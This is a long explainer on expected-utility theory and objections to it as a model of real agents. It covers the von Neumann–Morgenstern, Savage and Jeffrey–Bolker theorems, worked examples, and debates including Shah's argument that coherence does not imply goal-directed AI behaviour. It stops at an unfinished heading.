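# Objections to expected-utility theory as a model of real agents

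## What expected-utility theory says

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. Under its rule, an agent gives each possible result of an option a number, called a utility, for how good it is, then multiplies each utility by the probability of that result and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

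The rule does not specify where its numbers come from. Proofs called representation theorems derive them from an agent's preferences among uncertain options, provided those preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms. The theorems show that an agent who meets the axioms chooses as if by the rule, whatever goes on in the agent's head. Frank Ramsey sketched such a proof in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944, and Leonard Savage (1954) and Richard Jeffrey (1965) later built versions for agents who have to supply their own probabilities. The exact wording of the axioms matters because many objections to the theory target one of them, or the claim that some real agent satisfies them.

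### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. An outcome is a way things might turn out for the agent, such as a holiday in Cardiff or a broken leg. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and a sure thing counts as a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1.

The expression pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may be outcomes or other lotteries. The theory treats a draw in several stages as equivalent to a single draw with the same final probabilities. It therefore doesn't fit an agent who enjoys the suspense of a second draw, unless the suspense counts as part of the outcomes.

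Expected-utility theory builds on one relation, X ≽ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X to Y, which we write X ≻ Y. If both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, the agent is indifferent between them, which we write X ∼ Y.

The theory as stated so far leaves open what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that economists in the "revealed preference" tradition take preferences to be nothing more than choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgements about which option is more desirable, which explain the choices. The mathematics is the same on either reading, but the plausibility of the axioms depends on which reading is used.

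### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses four axioms. Presentations differ slightly, and the version below follows EJT's *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the use of such theorems in AI safety.

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Someone choosing between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo prefers Rome, prefers Oslo, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Whoever ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as cocoa, ranks tea at least as high as cocoa.
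- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin flip for an apple or a plum to a coin flip for a pear or a plum.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Someone who prefers £100 to £10, and £10 to a broken leg, will give up the £10 for a shot at the £100 if the risk to the leg is small enough, and won't if it is large enough.

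Completeness and transitivity together ensure that an agent's preferences rank all options without gaps or cycles. Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, since it excludes preferential gaps, where the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences can be money-pumped, meaning it would accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

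The other two axioms, independence and continuity, are about risk. Independence requires the agent to compare two lotteries only where they differ. In the fruit example, both flips carry the same half chance of a plum, so the plum can't affect the ranking, however much the agent likes plums. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every gamble containing it, and none so good that the agent accepts every gamble containing it. Some people reject this when the bad outcome is death and the prize is $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

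### The theorem

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms *if and only if* there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … is the sum of the utilities of X's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability in X.

One half of the theorem, that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easy to check. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are real numbers, which are ordered completely and transitively. Independence holds because replacing pY + (1 − p)Z with pX + (1 − p)Z changes expected utility by p(EU(X) − EU(Y)), whatever Z is. Continuity holds because the expected utility of pX + (1 − p)Z changes continuously from EU(Z) to EU(X) as p rises from 0 to 1. So expected utility can't represent the preferences of an agent who violates even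 one axiom. Critics who rely on counterexamples are using this half of the theorem.

The other half takes more work because we start with the axioms and have to construct the utilities. For each outcome between the best and the worst, we look for a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that some of these gambles are better than the sure outcome and some are worse, and the axioms together guarantee that exactly one value of p makes the agent indifferent. We call that value the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single overall probability of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. That probability is the lottery's expected utility,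 and the agent prefers whichever lottery makes it larger.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We can choose the scale, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), we offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, and vary the odds. The agent takes the gamble when the chance of A is 95% and takes B when it is 20%. It is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, so u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

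Now take two lotteries the agent has never seen. L gives A with probability 0.2, B with 0.6 and C with 0.2. M gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.1 and C with 0.4. Neither is obviously better, since M has the larger chance of the best outcome and also the larger chance of the worst. The expected utilities settle it:

EU(L) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62

EU(M) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57

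An agent that satisfies the axioms prefers L, and we can show this without mentioning utility. The agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A. By independence, it is therefore indifferent between L and a 62% chance of A (otherwise C), and between M and a 57% chance of A (otherwise C). It prefers A to C, so it prefers the 62% chance.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Multiply every utility by 10 and add 3, and nothing in the agent's ranking changes. Squaring the utilities is another matter, even though it keeps A above B and B above C:

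| Scale | A | B | C | Lottery L | Lottery M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 10u + 3 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| u² | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.549 |

Squaring the utilities ranks M first, which misrepresents the agent's preferences. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences by its expected values, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, but no other function does. Utility is like temperature in this way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes but are both valid scales.

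Only ratios of utility differences stay the same when the scale changes. The difference between A and B is 3/7 of the difference between B and C on both the original scale, 0.3/0.7, and the new one, (13 − 10)/(10 − 3). Ratios of utilities are meaningless because they change with the scale, and A is about 1.43 times B on the original scale but 1.3 times B on the new one. An outcome in isolation also has no definite amount of utility.

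Expected-utility theory also provides no basis for comparing utilities between people. Two travellers may both rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Amsterdam, and have identical preferences over every lottery among the three, even though one would be thrilled to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The same utility functions would represent both travellers' preferences.

### Preferences come first

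The theorem doesn't show that the agent in the example prefers L to M *because* L has the higher expected utility. We asked the agent about one of its preferences and recorded the answer as 0.7. We then calculated what else the agent must prefer if it satisfies the axioms. We did not discover a quantity inside the agent that caused it to prefer L.

Until the early 20th century, according to the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most writers thought of utility as a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain. Then ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that people's choices are the only secure basis for talk of utility. But choices among sure things reveal only the order of someone's preferences. If all we know is that someone prefers A to B to C, then 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 are equally good labels, and averaging them is pointless.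 Ramsey solved this problem by looking at choices made under uncertainty, a solution the chapter *Preference* credits von Neumann with rediscovering. These choices carry enough information to fix the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" for the extent to which an agent wants an outcome, for whatever reason. Utility in this theory does not mean pleasure, money or selfish advantage, so a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children's sake can be maximising expected utility. Reading the numbers as strengths of desire is sensible, though it goes beyond what the theorem proves. The axioms place no limit on what the agent wants. Someone who prefers a broken leg to £100 can satisfy all four, provided their other preferences are consistent with this one.

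### Savage: probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent faces lotteries with known probabilities, which fits roulette better than most real decisions. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics, but she has to judge how far they apply today. Savage's theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, doesn't need given probabilities. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella assigns a wet walk to rain and a comfortable one to no rain. The agent's preferences among acts reveal its beliefs. If someone strictly prefers betting on heads to betting on tails for the same prize, they evidently think heads more likely. Savage *defined* "more likely" this way, and one of his six axioms requires that the answer not depend on the prize. Another, the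 sure-thing principle, plays the role of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. It requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state makes no difference to how they rank. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all six axioms, there is exactly one probability function, together with a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

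EJT also states this theorem as an "if and only if", which is slightly too strong. Savage needed some of his axioms to make the measurement possible, and an agent can be consistent without satisfying them. One of these axioms requires that the agent not be indifferent between all acts. A completely indifferent agent violates it, but a utility function that gives every outcome the same number still represents that agent's preferences.

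### Jeffrey and Bolker: preferences over propositions

Savage's theory requires a strict division between acts, states and outcomes. One of his outcomes was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the value of the swim also depends on beliefs, because the swimmer might get cramp and drown. Jeffrey gave up the division. In his theory an agent has preferences over propositions, such as "I have a swim" or "it rains tomorrow", and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given that the proposition is true. Suppose a picnic in Alder Park is worth 10 to someone and one in Buckeye Park is worth 4, and they give the two parks probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Given that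 the picnic will be in one of the two, the probabilities are 0.75 for Alder and 0.25 for Buckeye, so "Alder or Buckeye" is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. It assumes completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity, and two axioms specific to the theory, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that, if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks between A and B. Broome notes that this is much weaker than independence, because it uses only the probabilities the agent actually gives the propositions and doesn't mix them at arbitrary odds. Impartiality is harder to motivate. It concerns a test for whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. We join each to a third proposition that is better or worse than they are, and see whether the agent is indifferent between the results. The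 axiom requires the test to give the same answer whatever third proposition we use. Jeffrey wrote that it "is there because we need it". Broome objects that the test makes sense only to someone who already half accepts expected-utility theory, though he adds that Savage's axiom about prizes is no better off.

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent never has to rank an impossible gamble, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. But the agent's preferences generally determine neither a single probability function nor a utility function unique up to scale and zero point. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences and still disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. The probabilities are unique in the special case where utility is unbounded both above and below.

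### From consistency to description

All three theorems concern the consistency of preferences. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are numbers that fit those preferences. They don't establish whether any person, firm or machine has such preferences, or whether it should.

Savage meant his axioms as a standard for rational choice. Experiments later showed that people often violate them, but many theorists thought this irrelevant to his argument, since a standard can be correct even if people fall short of it. But in *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argued that the case for the standard itself relies on assumptions that the experiments had refuted. Economists also use the same mathematics to describe and predict what buyers, investors and firms do. EJT observes that philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality *requires* an agent to satisfy the axioms,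 whereas writers on AI safety use them to argue that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy them.

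## Five claims made with the same theory

People who argue about expected-utility theory often mean different things by it. The essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that the theory treats utilities as static and has no serious account of deliberation, with its vacillation and distress. One reader replied that microeconomics predicts behaviour quite well from a very simple model of rational choice. Both could be right, because van Gelder was writing about how people decide and the reader was writing about what they end up doing.

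"Agents maximise expected utility" can mean at least five things:

- Rational agents ought to have preferences that fit the theory (the normative claim).
- The theory describes or predicts agents' choices, whatever goes on inside them (the as-if claim).
- Agents hold utilities and probabilities internally and compute with them (the mechanism claim).
- We understand agents by ascribing beliefs and desires that make their behaviour come out roughly as expected-utility maximisation (the interpretive claim).
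- Learning, selection or self-correction pushes capable agents towards fitting the theory (the tendency claim).

An experiment can refute one of these and leave the others standing.

### The normative claim

Savage wanted axioms that he could use to check his own decisions for consistency, much as we use logic to check our beliefs. When the French economist Maurice Allais asked him about a pair of hypothetical gambles, Savage's first answers violated his own sure-thing principle. He reconsidered, changed one answer, and described the change as correcting an error. The blog post *The Noble Savage* (2010) extends this attitude to everyone who answers as Savage first did. It leans towards calling such answers mistakes, and suggests that economists can be useful by pointing them out.

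The best evidence for the normative claim is that people often accept the correction. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) report that most people want their choices to be transitive, believe that they are, and are disturbed by evidence that they aren't. People react that way when they learn that they have contradicted themselves, not when they learn that they have an unusual taste in music.

Counting how often people violate the axioms can't refute a claim of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. A good argument that some violation does the agent no harm would count against Savage. So would a person who, like Allais, understands an axiom, sees that their choices violate it, and calmly stands by those choices.

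The claim also covers only preferences, not how to arrive at them. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, separate how people decide, how rational people should decide, and how we might help less rational people do better. Savage could agree that the best advice for someone with ten seconds to choose may be to follow a rule of thumb.

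### The as-if claim

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that an economist can turn the norm into a prediction by adding the hypothesis that people are largely rational. Milton Friedman's defence of the theory assumes less. In 1948 he and Savage compared someone choosing among risks to an expert billiard player, and in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) Friedman expanded the comparison into a general defence of economic models.

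We could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, judges the angles exactly and solves the equations instantly. Nobody thinks he does this. Asked how he chooses a shot, he may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. We trust the prediction because someone who couldn't reach roughly the same result, by whatever means, wouldn't be an expert. Friedman treated firms the same way. A businessman may tell an interviewer that he sets prices at average cost, but Friedman thought this no more relevant to the theory than the rabbit's foot. He judged the theory by whether firms behave as they would if they sought profit with full information.

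Friedman still required theories to be tested against evidence, and he illustrated the test with the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum. The formula works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch. It fails badly for a feather, and for the same ball dropped from 30,000 feet. Asking whether 15 pounds is "close to zero" is pointless until we know what we are dropping and how accurate an answer we need. A user of the formula therefore has to specify where it works and how large its errors are, and compare those errors with the errors of rival theories and the cost of using them.

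By that standard, the as-if claim fails wherever expected-utility theory predicts choices badly and a rival theory that is practical to use predicts them better. Luce warns that unambiguous evidence about a single principle of choice is harder to find than one might expect. Still, the as-if claim isn't testable until the person making it specifies which choices it covers.

### The mechanism claim

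Friedman's argument doesn't need the mechanism claim or support it. The claim is plainly true of some machines, because a programmer can write down a table of utilities, have the program estimate probabilities, and make it select the option with the highest expected utility. Whether it is true of brains is an empirical question. The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher comes close to holding that it is, arguing that neurons represent the values of the available options and that the brain chooses by comparing them. Such a view is attractive because it would explain why people choose as they do. We could then expect its predictions to hold in untested conditions, whereas an as-if model gives no such assurance.

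Evidence about how an agent chooses can count against the mechanism claim even when its choices look right. Suppose option A yields 200 units of utility in one state of the world and −200 in the other, while option B yields −500 in the first state and 500 in the second. If the first state has probability 0.6, A has an expected utility of 40 and B has −100. An agent that computes these sums correctly picks A every time.

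*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* offers Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's decision field theory as a more realistic alternative. In this theory, the agent's attention wanders between the two states, and A gains ground each time it settles on the first, while B gains ground each time it settles on the second. The agent acts when one option's lead reaches a threshold, which is high for important decisions and low for trivial ones. Someone in a hurry will therefore sometimes pick B, and will tend to stick with whatever they favoured at the start. The plain expected-utility calculation has no variable for time, so it can't be used to predict how long people take or how hurrying affects them. Measurements of deliberation time can therefore distinguish between the two mechanisms.

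### The interpretive claim

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe economic theory as a refined version of how people ordinarily explain actions. In their example, Franz buys a cappuccino at Starbucks, and the everyday explanation is that he wants coffee and believes Starbucks has some. Economic theory represents his desires with a utility function and his beliefs with a probability function.

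Philosophers such as David Lewis and Patrick Maher have made the practice central to their accounts of what beliefs and desires are. Their argument starts from how little behaviour alone shows about what someone believes or wants. Franz's walk to Starbucks also fits the hypothesis that he hates coffee and thinks Starbucks is a tea shop, or that he wants to be miserable and expects the cappuccino to help. We rule these out by looking for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything Franz does. Making sense of an action largely means showing that it was a good way to get what he wanted, given what he believed. The word "roughly" in the claim lets an interpreter allow that Franz sometimes makes mistakes, as long as his behaviour mostly makes sense.

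Behaviourists treat the theory's beliefs and desires as a way of redescribing what people do, rather than as something real. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of this view in 2008, under the name "mindless economics". They held that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that sciences often acquire new kinds of evidence, as biology did with better microscopes, and that a theory's content can go beyond its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up broken pots to learn how people lived. The fact that we can't observe desires directly doesn't show that they don't exist, any more than it does for electrons. Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) also argues that recent philosophical defences of the behaviourist position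 fail.

If Dietrich and List are right, Franz really wanted coffee, but it doesn't follow that he multiplied utilities by probabilities. They themselves reject the idea that economists should explain his purchase by his brain processes. So a realist about beliefs and desires can accept the interpretive claim and deny the mechanism claim.

A large class of behaviour that we understand better in some other way would count against the interpretive claim. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. We explain this by fear, which here seems to interfere with the usual route from belief and desire to action. Because the claim includes the word "roughly", it allows for a few cases like this, but it would be false if most behaviour were like this.

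### The tendency claim

Friedman defended the as-if claim for firms partly by arguing that firms whose habits happen to roughly maximise profit will prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources. He concluded that the survivors will look like maximisers even if none of them intended to maximise profit. In AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others make a related claim about advanced artificial agents, arguing that an agent that doesn't fit the theory is liable to waste resources.

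The tendency claim is about the direction in which agents are changing, so it can be true even if most present agents fit the theory badly. Evidence against it would include capable agents that keep violating an axiom without being worse off for it, and agents that notice their inconsistencies and fix them in a way that still doesn't fit the theory.

### Preferring an option "because" its utility is higher

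R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), the basic primer in its subject for at least two decades according to *This Week's Citation Classic*, warns readers against several fallacies about utility. The most important, which we have already met, is thinking that someone prefers a lottery *because* it has the higher utility. This is like saying that a football team won most of its matches because it finished top of the league. The game theorist Binmore calls it the causal utility fallacy.

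It is also a fallacy to think that a cautious agent should prefer the safer of two options with the same expected utility. The agent in the earlier worked example was indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A (utility 1) and a 30% chance of C (utility 0). We used that indifference to set the utility of B at 0.7, so the figure already reflects any caution the agent has. Subtracting something for risk would count that caution twice.

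Luce and Raiffa also warn against reading differences in utility as differences in strength of preference. The gap between B and C is 0.7 and the gap between A and B is only 0.3, but this shows only that the agent prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C. The agent might feel that going from C to B is as large an improvement as going from B to A, and simply dislike gambling.

These warnings apply to utilities that we derive from preferences, and they don't show that desires never cause choices. If neuroscientists could measure how strongly a person wants each outcome without using her choices, we could give an ordinary causal explanation that she chose an option because she expected more of what she wanted from it, and that explanation might be true. Someone who offers it is making the mechanism claim, or at least the claim that desires are real, and needs evidence beyond the representation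 theorem.

### What representation theorems can't establish

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we can't use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and desire are, or to justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility.

Their argument starts from the difference between fitting a description and having the psychology it describes. We can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while leaving his preferences as they were. He now wants Irene Adler to come to harm, but still acts to keep her safe. A representation theorem is based only on his preferences, so it gives the same probabilities and utilities as before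 the blow, and these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

To rule out cases like this, we need an extra assumption that ties the theorem's numbers to people's actual states of mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no version of this assumption works. The boldest version says that ordinary people satisfy the axioms and that the numbers describe what they believe and want. But many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries and wouldn't make the same drive to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A more cautious version says that people approximately satisfy the axioms. But rival theories at the same level of abstraction fit people better, and the rough truths that remain, such as that people will stake more on what they are more confident of, are ones we knew without the theorem. The most cautious version describes what our minds would be like *if* our preferences satisfied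 the axioms, but nobody has evidence about people whose preferences do.

The alternative is to make the assumption true by definition, so that "utility" just means whatever the theorem assigns. *Rejecting Representationalism*, an earlier draft of Meacham and Weisberg's paper, points out that everyone who has utilities in this sense then maximises expected utility automatically, and everyone who violates the axioms has no utilities to maximise. The norm of maximising expected utility therefore gives no guidance, because nobody can break it.

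The argument from the theorem to the norm has the same difficulty. Its premise is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. The theorem then shows that if they do, we are *representable* as maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that we ought to maximise the expected value of what we actually want. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of single malt in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits that of a possible maximiser with puritanical preferences, so the argument doesn't show that he is irrational.

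The philosopher David Christensen tried to repair the argument for the belief half of the theory by adding the norm that if you are more confident of one proposition than another, you should prefer to stake a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg answer that many different assignments of confidence meet this condition. The theorem shows only that one *probabilistic* assignment fits the preferences. Another assignment replaces each probability p that the theorem supplies with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 8, and 1 becomes infinite. The new numbers rank all propositions in the same order, so they meet Christensen's condition, but they violate every axiom of probability.

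A defender could retreat to the position that we ought to behave *as if* we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this concedes defeat, because it tells us little more than that our preferences should satisfy the axioms, which was the premise. But Savage could accept that, since he argued for the axioms directly and the normative claim requires only that preferences fit the theory. Meacham and Weisberg's argument does undermine a more ambitious norm, under which Jones would be at fault. It leaves the as-if claim unaffected, but it removes any support that the mechanism claim might seem to draw from the theorems, and it counts against an interpreter who looks at preferences and ignores fear, surprise and everything else that reveals what people believe.

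Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reaches a compatible position by a different argument. He argues that treating beliefs and utilities as psychologically real is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behaviourist reading, on which they merely represent preferences, to say how people should choose. This reverses the usual practice, in which economists mostly use the behaviourist reading to describe and philosophers mostly use the mental one to prescribe.

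### Assumptions that critics often add

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of artificial agents, remarked in an online discussion that objections usually involve "a pretty strict idea of what is supposed to fit EU theory". This was an impression, and he admitted that he hadn't engaged much with the objections. He doesn't defend the textbook picture himself, since he does without utility functions and requires only approximately coherent expectations. But his remark is easy to check against the theorems. Six assumptions recur in the objections, and only one of them is an axiom.

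- A stored utility function. The theorems don't require it, since they concern only the agent's preferences. Only the mechanism claim needs something like storage.
- Utility over complete states of the world. The theorems don't require this either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's outcomes can be as coarse as "a holiday in Cardiff", and Jeffrey's propositions can be as small as "I have a swim". But a coarse description causes trouble if it omits something the agent cares about, because its preferences may then seem to violate the axioms. Savage's theorem adds pressure towards detail, since it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. An umbrella isn't, so his outcomes have to mention whether the agent stays dry.
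- Selfish or monetary aims. The theorems don't require these, as the earlier case of the self-sacrificing mother shows, although Friedman quotes an old complaint that economics takes man to be "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the same mathematics to a company board that pursues shareholder value, whatever its members personally want.
- A complete ranking. This one is required. Completeness is an axiom of all three theorems, and versions that drop it, beginning with Robert Aumann's in 1962, no longer deliver a single utility function.
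- Aims that stay fixed over time. The theorems describe an agent's preferences at one moment, and tomorrow's may differ. Anyone who *measures* utilities by asking a series of questions does have to assume that they hold still in the meantime, and so does anyone who uses last year's choices to predict this year's.
- Unlimited computation. No axiom mentions calculation, and an agent could in principle fit the theory by luck or good design. Fitting it everywhere is nonetheless a huge demand. Savage's agent ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, and with only ten states and ten outcomes there are already ten billion of those. It would be surprising if a limited agent kept them all in order.

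So an objection to the claim that agents are selfish, or that they store utilities as numbers, doesn't apply to the theorems, though it may well apply to an economist's model or a particular theory of the brain. An objection to completeness does apply to the theorems. Independence isn't on the list because anyone who accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a description of an agent has already accepted it, however loosely they read the rest.

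### A shopper with a habit

A shopper buys the same £4 jar of coffee every Saturday without looking at the others. A jar beside it costs £3, and she likes the two equally in a blind tasting. Does she maximise expected utility?

The mechanism claim, that the theory describes a process in her head, is false of her purchase on Saturday, because she doesn't compare or add up anything. She may have compared the jars years ago and kept the result as a habit. If so, the claim might be true of her first purchase but false of the several hundred since.

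Whether the as-if claim holds depends on what we want to predict. For next Saturday's purchase, "the same as last week" predicts as well as any utility function and is simpler to use. A model that gives her utilities for coffee, money and not having to think does better if it also predicts when she will stop repeating that purchase. It might predict that she'll look around once the price reaches £6. If she does, the model passes Friedman's test. If the price reaches £8 and she still hasn't noticed, the model fails for that purpose, just as the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum fails for a feather falling through air.

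The interpretive claim holds in her case, mainly because it requires so little. We can certainly say that she wants coffee and believes the jar contains some, just as Franz did, but this doesn't explain why she ignores the £3 jar. We could ascribe a desire for routine, though perhaps it is truer that the other jar never crosses her mind. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* argues more generally that decision-theoretic models, read as accounts of the mental causes of choice, fail to capture much unreflective decision-making, as well as many choices that people make deliberately and for good reasons.

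It is harder to judge whether she is *irrational*, because repeating one choice violates no axiom. Suppose a friend puts both jars in front of her and she takes the cheaper one. Either she has contradicted herself, or Saturday's purchase included something that the friend's offer didn't, such as getting out of the shop quickly. To find out, we can confront her with her choice, as Allais did with Savage, by telling her that the habit costs £52 a year. If she is annoyed with herself and switches, she has recognised a mistake. If she replies that not having to think about coffee is worth £52, her preferences may be consistent.

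The tendency claim depends on whether anything would correct a shopper who overpays. A café that overpaid by £1 on each of thousands of jars might lose business to its rivals, as in Friedman's argument about firms, but a shopper can overpay by £1 a week for life without being forced out of the market.

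## What counts as an outcome, and whether the theory rules anything out

The shopper could defend buying the £4 jar by counting a quick exit from the shop as part of what she bought. But if she may add whatever she likes to the description of what she got, she can defend any purchase. Critics have long complained that expected-utility theory is empty because, whatever an agent does, some utility function makes it the best thing the agent could have done.

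The complaint is correct about one way of using the theory. The axioms constrain preferences among outcomes but don't specify what an outcome is, so the theory can be strict or rule nothing out, depending on how we define outcomes.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a very simple version of the complaint in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was answering an argument about AI systems much smarter than us. In that argument, agents that violate the axioms are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A much smarter system would spot any such failure that we could, so it would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous and conclude that the system would be too. Shah accepts that it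 would look like a maximiser but denies that this tells us how it would behave.

His construction starts from the agent's policy, a rule that gives its next action after every possible history of observations and actions. We then define a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy selects action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, the maximum possible, and would lose a point by doing anything else. So it maximises the total of U. We assumed nothing about the policy, so the same construction works for any agent.

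Suppose a robot only ever twitches, although at each of three moments its motor could make it twitch, roll forward or stay still. There are 27 possible sequences of actions. If each sequence scores one point per twitch, the robot gets the top score of 3. A cruder version gives 1 to the whole history that actually happens and 0 to the other 26. Chance makes no difference. If a gust of wind might knock the robot over, it will still twitch after falling and score the point.

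We can't use this utility function to predict the robot's behavior, because we had to know what the robot does before we could write the function down.

So if we know only that a system maximises the expected value of *some* utility function over histories, we know nothing about its behaviour, and we can't infer that it has goals in the ordinary sense. The twitching robot doesn't seem to have any, and nobody can exploit it, because there is nothing it minds losing. Shah adds that even an intelligent system could in principle be like this. It might contain machinery that predicts the future very accurately but never affects what the system does.

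This doesn't mean that intelligent systems will lack goals, or that maximisers are safe. Shah agrees "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build a brilliant predictor that only twitches, but he points out that this is a fact about the people building the systems and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. He also expects a system with an explicitly stored utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

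The construction also doesn't show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is empty. If the agent in the earlier worked example had picked lottery M over lottery L, it would have violated an axiom, given its other preferences. The test works because A is the same outcome whichever lottery it comes from. If we let "A, won in lottery M" and "A, won in lottery L" be different outcomes, we can give the first a higher utility and the violation disappears. Shah's histories distinguish outcomes more finely than any ordinary description would, since each includes everything the agent did and everything that happened.

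### The guest who never takes the largest slice

Economists knew about the problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. Her host then adds a large slice, and she takes the medium one. She seems to prefer small to medium and also medium to small, although adding a slice she doesn't take shouldn't change how she ranks the other two.

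Her choices make sense because taking the medium slice meant taking the largest on the first plate but not on the second. If we make "taking the largest slice" part of the outcome, her ranking is consistent: a medium slice taken politely, then a small slice taken politely, then a medium slice taken rudely.

Luce and Raiffa had given a similar example in *Games and Decisions*. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and orders salmon. The waiter then says that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but changes his order to steak, because a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can probably cook a steak. The longer menu changed his beliefs but not what he wants, so we can explain the switch without adding anything to the outcomes.

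An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the polite guest from the diner, or either of them from someone who is just muddled. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that purely internal consistency is an "essentially confused" idea. We can't judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This is a serious problem for economists in the revealed-preference tradition, but less so for most philosophers, who can ask the guest about her aims.

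### Which differences may count

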